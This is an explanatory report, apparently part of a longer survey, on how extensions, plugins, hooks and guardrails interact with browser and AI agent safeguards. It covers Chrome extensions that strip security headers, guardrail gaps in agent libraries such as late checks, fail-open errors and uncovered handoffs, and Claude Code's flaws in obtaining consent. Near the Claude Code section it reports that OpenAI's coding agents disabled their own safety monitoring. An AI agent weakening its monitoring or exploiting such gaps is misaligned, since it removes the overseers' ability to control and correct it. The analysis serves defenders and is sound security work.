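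Chrome's rule for combining extensions' responses to a request depended on the type of action. If any extension cancelled the request, Chrome cancelled it, which is a restrict-only rule. If several tried to change the headers, Chrome applied only the change from the most recently installed extension, even if that change removed a protection.

### Agarwal's study of three store snapshots

Agarwal (2022), in *Helping or Hindering?*, measured how often extensions altered security headers. On three occasions, he downloaded the extensions available in Chrome's store and selected those with the permissions needed to alter headers. He added code to each one that logged the headers just before and after the extension's function ran. An automated browser loaded each extension and visited the sites it was written for, or 100 of the most popular sites if the extension worked everywhere. Some extensions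 worked only on sites the browser couldn't reach, or only after a user's click, so he modified these to run on his own test site.

| | June 2020 | February 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extensions in the snapshot | 166,932 | 154,415 | 147,334 |
| Extensions with both network permissions | 14,821 | 7,972 | 6,720 |
| Extensions that altered Content-Security-Policy | 319 | 339 | 376 |
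| Extensions that altered X-Frame-Options | 281 | 317 | 321 |

The number of extensions with both permissions fell by more than half, but this doesn't show that developers had become more careful. Agarwal looked at a sample of 20 to explain the removals, and 17 were wallpaper extensions that seemed to come from a single vendor. The number of extensions that altered the two main headers rose slightly over the same period.

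Across the three snapshots, 1,129 different extensions altered at least one security header. Of these, 867 changed headers that websites send and 315 changed headers that the browser sends to websites; 53 did both. Some of these extensions add protection, such as NoScript, which uses Content-Security-Policy to block content. But most changes to the two main headers, X-Frame-Options and Content-Security-Policy, weakened them. The clearest case was X-Frame-Options, which 446 extensions removed and only four added where a site had sent none. Another 205 extensions removed Content-Security-Policy entirely.

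These extensions made up a small share of the store, but some were popular. Agarwal counted at least 5.3 million installations of available extensions that removed X-Frame-Options on at least one site. The 2020 version of Fair AdBlocker, which had over a million installations, removed Content-Security-Policy on Google, eBay and many other sites. FasterTabs removed every header whose name ended in "icy".

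### Why ordinary extensions did it

Agarwal wrote to the developers of 327 Chrome extensions and 47 Firefox extensions and received 30 replies. In 24, developers gave a harmless purpose for altering headers, such as adding images or frames from elsewhere. Some did not know that the change affected security. So few replies are weak evidence about the rest, but Agarwal also examined 50 extensions himself and found that 44 altered headers to provide the features they advertised.

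The headers often interfered with those features. A dashboard that shows several websites in one tab has to display them in frames, which X-Frame-Options may forbid. Content-Security-Policy may block a script that an extension adds to a page. MarkDown Viewer, which displays plain-text documents in a more readable form, removed the policy on every site so that its script could run.

Developers often removed far more protection than they needed to. An extension that loads one script from one server could add that server to the site's policy and leave the rest unchanged. A tool that needs frames on one social network could change the headers only there, or open the page in a pop-up window instead. According to its description, Loop11 User Testing would be inactive except during a test the user had joined, but it altered headers on every page while it was switched on.

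Few people were likely to notice the missing protection. It caused the developer no trouble, and the page worked normally for the user. The website's operator had sent the correct header and had no obvious way to learn that the browser never applied it. Agarwal found that none of the most popular extensions' descriptions mentioned the loss of clickjacking protection. He proposed that browser stores run his test on every update and warn users about extensions that weaken security headers. Contacting developers had a limited effect, since 220 of the 327 Chrome extensions were still altering headers in January 2022.

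Agarwal's method would probably have missed a malicious extension that waited for a particular trigger, and he assumed that the changes he found had no hostile purpose. The study therefore provides little evidence of how many attackers remove headers deliberately. He also recorded changes to headers rather than successful attacks, and the harm from a missing header depends on the website. His count is a minimum because some extensions alter headers only after the user changes a setting.

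He found the same behaviour in Firefox on a smaller scale. Of 23,363 extensions available in April 2021, 2,551 had the necessary permissions and 84 altered a security header.

### The withdrawn figure

In *First, Do No Harm*, an earlier paper for a February 2021 workshop, Agarwal and Stock reported a much higher number, more than 2,400 Chrome extensions that tampered with security headers. The news site The Record gave the exact figure as 2,485 in *Thousands of Chrome extensions are tampering with security headers*, and Jeff Hodges of Google quoted the paper's claim on a web standards mailing list.

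The researchers then found two errors, explained in the Secure Web Applications Group's *Critical errors in our recent MADweb paper* (2021). They had visited each site first without the extension and then with it, and attributed any difference in the headers to the extension. But some servers don't send the same headers every time. One LinkedIn address included a particular instruction in its responses to only four of ten requests. Their recording tool also sometimes missed headers when an extension was handling the same request, so the extension appeared to have removed them.

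Agarwal and Stock could not tell how many of the results were false, so they asked the workshop to withdraw the paper. The organisers left it online with a note above the summary marking it as incorrect. The 2022 study avoided both errors by recording the headers inside the extension during a single visit. It found 647 extensions altering security headers in June 2020, even though it checked more kinds of header than the workshop paper.

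### Manifest V3 and declared rules

Google has since changed what Chrome extensions can do through Manifest V3, a new version of the extension system that developers could try from December 2020. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) summarises the main restrictions. An extension may no longer run code that it fetches from a remote server or builds from text while running. Most extensions also can no longer pause a network request while their own code decides how to handle it.

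Instead, an extension gives Chrome a list of rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a pattern in a web address, and an action, such as blocking the request. *Declarative Net Request*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser evaluates these rules on the extension's behalf. Microsoft's new platform for Windows security products works in much the same way, with Microsoft's driver running the vendors' rules.

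An ad blocker can therefore block requests without seeing their contents. Some of its rules come in files inside the extension, which reviewers can read before publication, but it can add others later. Extensions that an organisation's administrators install by policy can still use the older method.

Under the new system, other extensions can still observe requests if they have permission, although they can't hold them up. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) reports that Manifest V3 extensions could still steal cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a logged-in user.

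Extensions can still remove security headers. According to Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest*, a rule may set a header to a new value, add to it or remove it if the extension has permission for the site. Google does not class these rules as "safe", a category limited to blocking or allowing requests and upgrading them to an encrypted connection, so an extension can add only about 5,000 of them while it is running, instead of 30,000. That limit does little to protect websites, because a single rule can remove a header from every site the extension has access to.

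Some developers continued to alter security headers after moving to Manifest V3. Of the 13,521 Manifest V3 extensions Agarwal found in June 2022, 82 had rule files that altered these headers, and another 118 added rules at run time that might have done so. DSM Auto-Paste, for example, had removed the Content-Security-Policy and X-Frame-Options headers with running code, and now removed both with declared rules. Most extensions had not yet moved to Manifest V3, so these counts don't show how common the practice is today.

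Chrome resolves conflicts between extensions differently for requests and headers. If one extension's rule blocks a request and another's allows it, Chrome blocks it. For headers, it applies the rules of the most recently installed extension first, and once a rule has removed a header, no later rule can change it. A dashboard extension that removes the Content-Security-Policy header can therefore prevent a security extension installed earlier from setting a strict one.

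### What makers of content blockers object to

Content blockers are extensions that stop advertisements and trackers from loading, so they are also part of many users' protection. Their makers complain that Manifest V3 weakens them along with the extensions Google wanted to restrain. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) sets out their main objections:

- Rules written in advance are less flexible than running code when a new kind of advertisement or tracker appears.
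- Chrome limits the number of rules, and extensions have to share part of the allowance.
- Chrome now suspends an extension's background code when it is idle, which might let advertisements reappear briefly.

Whether the second objection holds depends on which other extensions the user has installed. Chrome guarantees each extension 30,000 rules in its files and provides another 300,000 for all extensions to share, according to Google's *Content filtering*. EasyList, which most ad blockers use, has about 35,000 network rules. A blocker on its own has plenty of room, but it could run short if other extensions had used up the shared allowance.

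Raymond Hill, developer of the blocker uBlock Origin, built an experimental version that relied entirely on declared rules. Among other things, it could not hide leftover page elements or add its own Content-Security-Policy (gHacks' *uBlock Origin Minus*). This was partly because Hill had chosen not to request permission to read and change websites. His later version, uBlock Origin Lite, also leaves network filtering to the browser. It needs no permanent process of its own, which largely avoids the problem of suspended code (Hill, in *uBlock Origin Lite*).

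Some users and developers suspect a commercial motive because Google earns money from advertising. Google says it wants to improve privacy, security and performance, and it has made some concessions. It raised the limits on rules after consulting the makers of blockers, and Google's *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3* describes a change that makes rule lists smaller.

So far, the measured effect on blocking has been small. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites, in ten separate runs. It found no statistically significant loss in the blocking of advertisements or trackers, and the new version of Stands blocked about six more trackers than the old one. Two further samples of websites gave similar results. However, the new versions left more empty spaces where advertisements had been. The tests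 show that blockers still work on ordinary sites, despite fears that they would stop, but not whether they will adapt as quickly when advertisers change their methods, or whether they will replace features for users who write their own rules.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records that Chrome disabled the remaining Manifest V2 extensions for ordinary users in July 2025 and ended support completely with version 139. It gives 31 August 2026 as the date for removing the last of them from the Chrome Web Store, which CyberInsider points out also affects people who install extensions from there in other browsers. As of 2024, Firefox still let Manifest V3 extensions use their own code to hold up and change requests. Content blockers keep their flexibility there, but so does any other extension the user grants the same permission.

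## Callbacks and guardrails in agent programming libraries

Many developers build agents with a programming library that runs the loop between a model and its tools. They write their own tools and safety checks as ordinary code, and often add other people's packages. Four widely used libraries are LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect as open source in May 2024 for testing what AI models can do. All four libraries let a developer attach a check that can stop a tool call, but they differ in what happens when checks disagree, finish late or break.

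The table summarises the documented behaviour. LangChain has two columns because it has two separate systems of hooks.

| | LangChain callbacks | LangChain middleware | OpenAI guardrails | Google ADK plugins | Inspect approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it run? | When a model or tool starts, finishes or fails | Before, after or around a model call; around a tool call | On the first input and final output; before and after a tool | Before and after model and tool calls, among other points | Before a tool call |
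| Can it block? | Not by default | Yes | Yes, but an input check may finish too late | Yes | Yes |
| How do several combine? | Each runs in turn; LangChain ignores their answers | The first in the list wraps the rest | Tool checks run until one refuses | They run until one returns a value | They run until one decides |
| What if one breaks? | LangChain logs a warning and continues | The error may crash the agent | The SDK guide doesn't specify; a companion package continues by default | The run raises an error | A failed display of the call leads to rejection |
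| What can it miss? | Events the handler ignores | Model output and tool results, in the default personal-data check | Handoffs, hosted tools and some built-in tools | Workflow-node tools, in the signature check | Tool calls made by scripts in one mode of Codex CLI |
| Does it share a process with other packages? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Hooks that watch and hooks that block

LangChain's callbacks are for monitoring. LangChain's *BaseCallbackHandler* lists the events they can receive, such as a tool starting, finishing or failing. LangChain ignores the value a callback returns. If a callback raises an error, LangChain logs a warning and continues, as the source code reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *handle_event()* shows. A developer can make LangChain pass the error on, but that setting is off by default, according to LangChain's *raise_error*.

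By default, LangChain logs an error raised by a callback and carries on. This is sensible for logging callbacks, since a full disk or a formatting mistake shouldn't stop the agent's work. It is wrong for permission checks, because if a callback refuses a tool call by raising an error, LangChain logs the refusal and runs the tool anyway.

LangChain's *Custom middleware* describes how middleware can block a tool call. A hook around the call receives the request and a function that carries it out. The hook can call that function once, call it several times to retry after a failure, or not call it, so the tool does not run. Other hooks run before or after each model call and can end the run early. LangChain builds its own guardrails as middleware. Its *Guardrails* describes one that waits for a person's approval before chosen tools run, and another that looks for personal data such as email addresses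 and credit card numbers.

ADK uses the same hooks to record a run and to intervene in it. According to Google's *Plugins*, a hook that returns nothing lets the run continue, so it can just record what happened. If the hook returns a value before a tool call, ADK skips the tool and uses that value as the result. A plugin can therefore refuse an unauthorised user by returning an error message. Developers register a plugin once and it applies to every agent, model and tool in the application, whereas an ordinary ADK callback applies to only one of them. Google recommends plugins for security rules.

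An Inspect approver has to give an explicit decision. AISI's *Tool Approval* lists five:

- "Approve" runs the call.
- "Modify" runs it with different arguments.
- "Reject" refuses it and tells the model why.
- "Escalate" passes it to the next approver.
- "Terminate" ends the current test case.

In Inspect, an approver that modifies a tool call must return a new copy. If it alters the original and approves that instead, the call doesn't run. The approver also may not substitute a different tool. The log keeps both the model's proposed call and the modified one.

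### Checks that finish too late

A check that can block an agent may still finish too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes input guardrails, which examine the user's request. By default, the SDK runs them alongside the agent to reduce delay. OpenAI warns that the model may already have "consumed tokens or run tools" by the time a guardrail detects a problem.

Suppose a shop's agent receives a request to cancel an order, and the input guardrail uses a second model to decide whether the request is legitimate. The agent might cancel the order before the second model has answered. If the second model then rejects the request, the guardrail stops the run, but the order has already been cancelled. A developer can prevent this by changing one setting so that the agent waits for the guardrail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting when the cost or risk of starting the agent is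 too high.

The SDK's tool guardrails run immediately before and after a particular tool, so they don't have this problem. A developer can also mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the SDK pauses the run and gives the application a record of the run's state. The application can store the record, wait for a person to decide and later resume the same run.

LangChain developers also choose when to run a safety check. A hook that runs after the agent has finished can replace an unsafe answer, but it can't undo the agent's tool calls. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a third-party package for LangChain that checks the model's output after every model call, so it can examine a proposed tool call before the tool runs.

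Streamed output creates a smaller version of the same problem, because part of a credit card number may reach the user before a check recognises it. If a developer turns on LangChain's personal-data check for output, the check holds back the last 128 characters of each block until more text arrives. LangChain warns that the beginning of a longer match can still get through.

### How the order of checks matters

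OpenAI's tool guardrails follow the restrict-only rule. If a guardrail allows a call, the SDK runs the next guardrail, or the tool if none are left. If any guardrail rejects the call, the SDK skips the tool.

Inspect tries approvers in order and uses the first answer it gets. In AISI's example, the policy sends shell and Python calls to a person and approves everything else automatically. The automatic approver covers all tools and comes last. If it came first, it would approve the shell and Python calls too, and the person would never see them. Inspect rejects any call that no approver in the policy covers, so forgetting to list a tool blocks it.

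Inspect also replaces whole policies instead of combining them. A policy chosen by the person running an evaluation overrides one written by the task's author. Code inside the evaluation can then replace that policy for part of the run, and Inspect restores it afterward. AISI's example uses this to require human approval for a critical section, but the replacement policy could also be less strict. Anyone relying on Inspect's approvals therefore has to trust the evaluation's code as well as the policy file.

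ADK runs plugins in the order the developer lists them and stops at the first one that returns a value. Before a tool call, a plugin can't grant permission by returning a value, because any returned value prevents the tool from running. But after the call, a plugin that returns a tidied version of the tool's result keeps later plugins from seeing it, including one meant to remove confidential data. Google cautions that returning a value also skips the callbacks attached to individual agents, models and tools.

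LangChain's hooks around a call are nested. The first middleware in the list wraps the second, and so on down to the innermost, which calls the model or tool. LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first. In that position, a check runs before any other middleware can cancel the call, and if it blocks the call, nothing inside it runs. But middleware further in can still change the request after the check has passed it.

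The same trade-off arises in ADK, where one plugin's changes to a tool's input pass to the next callback, according to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*. The first check in the list is the most certain to run, but the last one receives the call closest to its final form. OpenAI suggests putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. Google similarly suggests building limits into the tool itself, for example by letting a database tool query only certain tables. These checks run on the arguments the tool will use, but the developer has to write them separately for each tool.

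The order also depends on who can add plugins. Google's ADK lets someone add plugins from the command line when starting a Python agent, without changing the agent's code. ADK puts these after the plugins the application has registered, so they can't return a response first.

### When a check breaks

In the Python version of ADK, an error inside a plugin's hook normally reaches the application as a runtime error, so the run doesn't continue as if the check had passed. If the error comes from a hook that reports a failed agent or run, ADK instead logs it and continues to the next plugin, which is reasonable because these hooks can't affect the outcome.

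LangChain's advice is more general: developers should handle errors gracefully and not let middleware crash the agent. That works for middleware that counts messages, but the developer of a safety check still has to decide whether an error should refuse the action or let it through. The personal-data check can be set to block by raising an error, so code that suppressed every middleware error would suppress those refusals too.

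OpenAI offers a separate package of ready-made guardrails that works with the Agents SDK. If a guardrail can't run, for example because the developer misspelled a model's name, the package by default reports that the guardrail found nothing wrong, and the agent continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". A stricter setting, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error instead. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean the opposite, refusal by default, so a developer who knows the older meaning could easily pick the wrong mode.

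Guardrails can easily go wrong without crashing, even in OpenAI's short examples. In its SDK guide, an output guardrail uses a second model to check whether an answer contains maths, and treats a missing reply as "no". An input guardrail in the same guide is meant to block maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it would let homework through and block everything else. OpenAI's guide to human review has the correct condition.

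Inspect fails closed in several documented cases. Some tools come with code that formats their calls for a reviewer to read. If that code fails before the tool runs, Inspect rejects the call instead of showing the reviewer a substitute display. It also rejects a call if an approver chooses "modify" without supplying the modified version. These rules can interrupt an evaluation over a minor bug, but the person running it will find out about it.

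### Calls that never reach the check

OpenAI states that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere". In the SDK, one agent can hand a conversation to another, but input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. For example, a reception agent might pass a customer to a refunds agent, which then passes the customer to an agent that writes the closing message. The refunds agent's input and output guardrails would never run, even though it handles the money. OpenAI therefore warns developers not to rely on agent-level guardrails alone when every tool call needs a check.

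Tool guardrails also have gaps. They cover functions that the developer has turned into tools, but not tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files. The built-in tools are among the most powerful an agent can have. For shell commands and edits, OpenAI recommends human approval, a separate mechanism. Tool guardrails don't cover handoffs between agents either, because handoffs take a different route through the SDK, as OpenAI explains in the Japanese edition of its guide.

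ADK has an optional plugin that signs each tool call stored in a session's history and runs the tool only if the signature is valid. This guards against someone inserting or altering a call in the history. Google notes that the plugin doesn't check tools that run as workflow nodes, which are steps in a sequence the developer defined.

Three security notices published in July and August 2026 disclosed incomplete mediation in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel, which let tools run without a genuine request from the model. The notices are AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) and another record from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

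Inspect is stricter about tool calls it doesn't carry out itself. Some tools run on remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. If the model's provider calls such a tool directly, Inspect can't review the call. So when an approval policy is active, Inspect raises an error instead of giving the provider access to the server. The developer can connect the server through Inspect instead, so that the policy covers calls to its tools.

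Inspect can also test agents that have their own loop and run their own tools, reviewing the tool calls in each model response before the agent receives it. If an approver rejects any call, Inspect withholds the entire response and asks the model to try again. It ends the test case after three rejected responses in a row. When such an agent runs in a sandbox and asks to use a tool outside it, Inspect normally allows the call only if the model proposed it, and then only once and with the approved arguments. Developers can turn off this rule for particular tools.

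AISI documents one remaining gap in Inspect's policy. In the "code mode" of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, the model writes a script that may call several tools. The policy checks the call that starts the script but not the script's own calls to tools outside the sandbox. Those calls work only if the developer has turned off the matching rule.

An approval in these agents' logs shows that Inspect permitted a call, but the call may not have run, because Inspect may have discarded it along with a rejected one. The logs also omit decisions by the built-in automatic approver, so AISI advises anyone who needs a complete record to use a different approver.

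### Why developers keep checks in the process

All four libraries load checks as ordinary functions or objects in the developer's program. AISI's *Approvers* explains that Inspect's approvers can even come from other people's packages, which a policy file refers to by name. Loading checks this way puts them in the same memory as the rest of the program's code, but it also has advantages.

One reason to run checks inside the agent's own process is speed. Calling a function takes less time than sending a message to another process, and agents may make many tool calls in a single task. But this matters mainly for simple rules, such as a list of permitted commands. If a check has to wait for a second model, the time added by the message will usually be negligible, as it was for logins to OpenSSH's server after it was split into separate processes.

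Access to context is a better argument for putting checks inside the framework. An Inspect approver receives the tool call and the conversation that led to it, and LangChain's hooks can read the agent's current state. Before the agent sends an email, a check can therefore take into account whether the user asked for it. A monitor of system calls would detect only a program opening a network connection. But more context isn't always better. For sensitive security work, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact action and "only the context needed to evaluate it".

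In-process checks are also easy to adopt. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to add three checks to an agent through hooks "without changing your existing tools or agent logic". To move the tools into a separate process, the developer would have to decide what messages the two sides may exchange and which permissions each needs. If that were the only option, many small projects would probably have no tool-level checks.

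These are good reasons to use in-process checks against a model's mistakes or a user's unsuitable requests. Such checks protect much less against a hostile package in the same program, which could replace the check or call the tool directly. Sending the decision elsewhere doesn't solve this by itself. AISI suggests that an approver could consult a person on a remote system, but the code that sends the request and acts on the answer would still run inside Inspect. In its guidance for security work, OpenAI therefore advises developers to supplement the SDK's own checks with independent limits on files, networks, identities and projects, and to refuse the action if the reviewer is unavailable.

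## Claude Code: hooks and settings that arrive with a project

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can edit files and run shell commands. Developers who build agents with a programming library write the safety checks themselves, but Claude Code is a finished program that users control through settings files, some of which come from other people. In 2025, security researchers found three flaws that let a project's settings run commands or redirect data without the user's proper consent.

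### Who owns each setting

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* describes five levels of settings. When several levels set the same option, Claude Code normally uses the value from the highest one.

| Level, highest first | Who controls it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation | Every machine the organisation deploys them to |
| Command line | The user | One session |
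| Project local | The user | One project |
| Shared project | Anyone who can change the project's files | Everyone working on the project |
| User | The user | All of that user's projects on the machine |

A project's shared settings override the user's general preferences. This is convenient for a team that wants everyone to use the same model, and a member who disagrees can override the choice in a local file. But someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar project won't have written a local file for it, so the project's settings apply.

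### Why a project's settings file is an extension

A Claude Code settings file can define hooks, most of which are shell commands. Teams use them to format code after each edit or to block changes to sensitive files. A project can also include a list of MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools. Claude Code starts these servers by running commands from the list, and the project's settings can approve the servers in advance.

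This makes the settings file an extension, because someone other than Anthropic writes it and Claude Code runs the commands it contains. The file comes with the project's code, so users don't install it separately. Anyone with permission to change the project's repository can change the settings too. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook* that developers tend to regard such files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

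A hook runs in a separate process, unlike a plugin for the agent OpenClaw, which runs inside the agent's process. The hook still has the user's access to files and networks.

### Three flaws in obtaining consent

When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, investigated what a project's settings could do despite this dialog.

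The researchers started with hooks. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code asked before running ordinary shell commands, so they expected it to ask before running hooks too. Instead, a project's hook ran as soon as they accepted the dialog. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, but accepting it still allows the project's hooks to run. The fix therefore depends on users reading the warning and judging the project correctly.

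The new dialog also warned about commands that start MCP servers. However, the project's settings could approve the project's own servers, and Claude Code would then run the commands to start them before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that MCP servers cannot start until the user approves, regardless of the project's settings.

In the last flaw, a project could change the address where Claude Code sends its requests to Anthropic, and Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog. Each request included the user's API key, a secret that gives access to their account, so a hostile project could have sent the key to its author. The researchers found that a stolen key could also expose files shared by a whole team. Anthropic fixed the flaw by delaying all such requests until the user accepts the dialog.

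In both the server and address flaws, Claude Code acted on the project's settings before its consent step. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which also applies during start-up.

| | Hooks | MCP servers | Request address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point reported the flaw | 21 July 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Anthropic fixed it | 26 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
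| Anthropic published a notice | 29 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Identifier | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |

Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026, after all three issues had been fixed. The account gives dates for the fixes but no version numbers. The official record for CVE-2025-59536, reproduced in GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

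Accounts differ on whether CVE-2025-59536 refers to the hooks flaw or the MCP server flaw. The official record describes code that could run before the user accepted the trust dialog, which matches the server flaw. The hook in Check Point's test ran only after the researchers had accepted the dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline also links the CVE to the server flaw, and the official record cites a different Anthropic notice from the one for hooks.

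When Anthropic published the record in October 2025, CISA listed no known exploitation. Users with automatic updates received the fix automatically.

### What now waits for the user's trust

According to Anthropic, project permission rules that allow actions now take effect in Claude Code only after the user trusts the folder in a dialog that lists them. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply immediately, because they can only restrict the agent.

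Anthropic has also stopped projects from turning on bypassPermissions, a mode that skips permission prompts. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could turn it on. Now only the user's general settings, the organisation or the command line can do so.

The trust dialog never appears when developers run Claude Code from a script, so automated runs skip the consent step. Anthropic advises developers to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run, and provides options to ignore the repository's settings or turn off hooks.

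A user can't reliably turn off a project's hooks from their general settings, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn the hooks back on. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that neither a user nor a project can turn off hooks in managed settings, so an organisation that relies on a hook for security should put it in managed settings.

### How rules and hooks combine

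Claude Code merges the permission rules from all five levels and applies the first match, regardless of which level it comes from. It checks first for rules that deny the call, then for rules that require a prompt, then for rules that allow it. For example, if an organisation denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a user can't make an exception for a harmless command that only lists files. A denial from the user or the project also blocks something the organisation allows, unless the organisation accepts only its own rules.

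Hooks can also decide whether a tool call can run. All matching hooks run at the same time, and Claude Code applies the most restrictive decision. One hook's denial doesn't stop the others from running, so a logging hook still writes to its log when another hook blocks the call.

If a hook returns "allow", Claude Code can skip the usual permission prompt, but it still applies deny rules and rules that require a prompt. For example, if a project has a rule requiring a prompt before the agent uploads code, the agent still has to ask, even if a hook approves every command. If the hook instead denies the upload, Claude Code blocks it, even if a permission rule allows it.

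Mods, another type of extension that users can install, are an exception. A mod can return its decision on a call after the hooks have finished. By default, it can't overturn a denial on a machine with managed settings or in a session signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. In other cases, it can approve a call that a deny rule or a hook has refused, so an individual developer who installs such a mod has to trust it as much as the permission system itself.

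A broken hook usually fails open. Hooks written as shell commands report their result through an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means no objection, and code 2 blocks the call. After any other code, Claude Code normally proceeds with the call unless the hook supplied a valid written answer. Programs conventionally return 1 after an error, so a safety script that crashes may let the call through. The hook's author can prevent this by setting failures to block the call.

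### Settings the agent can change

Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including changes to hooks and permissions, without a restart (Anthropic). This is useful when a developer corrects a rule, but the agent also edits files in the project, so Claude Code treats the project's settings folder as a protected path. In bypassPermissions mode, it writes there without prompting. Anthropic recommends that mode only in isolated environments such as containers.

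Users can add a hook that logs changes to settings files or blocks them from taking effect. This helps users notice unexpected edits, but they have to set up the hook in advance.

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's developers fixed a similar flaw that let the agent change its own approval settings (CVE-2025-53773). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two coding agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that can write to the place where a protection is stored effectively controls that protection, whether it changes it because of an attack, a mistake or a misunderstood instruction.

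### Settings only an administrator can change

Managed settings can prevent an agent from changing the organisation's rules. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes several ways to deliver them, including a file in a system directory, device-management software and Anthropic's online console. On Linux, the file belongs in a directory that ordinary users normally can't write to, so an agent running with an ordinary user's rights normally can't edit it either.

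Some options work only in managed settings. For example, an administrator can make Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects, or block their hooks and MCP servers. Another option allows only hooks that the organisation has supplied or approved, plus any from a program that runs Claude Code through Anthropic's development kit (Anthropic). These options address the weakness in the usual order of precedence, which lets a project's settings override the user's.

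For a few options, the stricter value applies even if it comes from a lower level. A user or project can, for instance, stop the agent's file tools from reading outside its working folders, and the organisation's settings can't override that.

How Claude Code handles an invalid managed setting depends on the setting. If the option that restricts hooks has an invalid value, Claude Code treats it as on. It treats an invalid list of permitted MCP servers as empty, so no MCP servers may run. But it ignores an invalid minimum version, because Anthropic didn't want an administrator's typo to stop everyone from starting the program.

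By default, Claude Code starts without waiting to download the latest settings from the online console, so it still starts if the download fails. An organisation can instead require a fresh download, and Claude Code then exits if it can't get one. This enforces the settings more strictly, but a network fault can stop developers from using the agent.

An organisation may also think a policy is in force when it isn't. If it delivers managed settings by more than one method, Claude Code by default takes most options from the highest-ranked source and ignores the other sources without warning. A developer can run a status command to see which sources Claude Code used and which it skipped.

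Managed settings don't protect against a developer with administrator rights on the machine, who can edit the file. Device-management software can restore it on a schedule, and Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that the operating system can protect a file deployed this way from user changes. The rules also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict other agents on the same machine.

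### The operating-system sandbox

Claude Code matches permission rules for shell commands against the text of a command, and a differently worded command can often run the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule against a command isn't a security boundary around the program it names. Similarly, a rule against reading a secret file covers the agent's built-in file tools and common commands such as "cat", but it doesn't cover a Python script that opens the file itself.

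For stronger limits, Claude Code has an optional sandbox in which the operating system restricts which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. The restrictions also apply to any programs those commands start, so they would cover the Python script. They don't depend on the model's judgement, so they remain in place even if hostile text leads the model to run a harmful command.

The settings files and permission rules define the sandbox's limits, so its protection still depends on who can change them. An administrator can require Claude Code to use only the organisation's list of permitted network addresses.

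Turning on the sandbox also reduces the number of prompts, because by default most sandboxed commands run without one, even if the user has a general rule requiring a prompt for every shell command. A more specific rule, such as one for uploading code, still produces a prompt. This is reasonable if the sandbox's limits are tight, because the operating system can block an action that a tired user might have approved. If the limits are loose, the user loses a chance to stop a harmful command and gets little protection in return.

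The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which rely on Claude Code's permission checks.

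## OpenClaw: plugins that run inside the agent's own process

Unlike Claude Code's hooks, OpenClaw's plugins run inside the agent's own process. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that first appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and can run shell commands, read email and act through the user's online accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reported that by May 2026 it had become the sixth most-starred project on GitHub.

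Users can extend OpenClaw with skills and native plugins. A skill is a set of written instructions that tell the model how to do a task, sometimes with programs that the agent can run through its tools. A native plugin is code that OpenClaw itself loads and runs.

### Plugins in the Gateway

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, receives messages, calls the model and runs tools. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* explains that native plugins run in this process without a sandbox, inside the same trust boundary as OpenClaw's own code. They can add tools, hooks, network handlers and background services. A bug in a plugin can crash the Gateway, and a malicious plugin is "equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process".

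Users can set permissions for some hooks. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, a plugin from outside the project needs permission to use the hooks that read conversations. A second setting can stop a plugin from changing the model's instructions. A third, off by default even for plugins that come with OpenClaw, lets a plugin rewrite the final request to the model.

OpenClaw's maintainers warn that these settings are "not a sandbox". The settings control which hooks a plugin may register, but they don't limit what its code can do once it has loaded. They also don't cover every hook that can read message text. For example, a hook on tool calls needs no conversation permission, even though a tool call may contain an email the agent is about to send.

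Users can also restrict OpenClaw to a list of permitted plugins. The list contains only the plugins' identifiers, so it doesn't verify where their code came from.

### One tool call, from policy to approval

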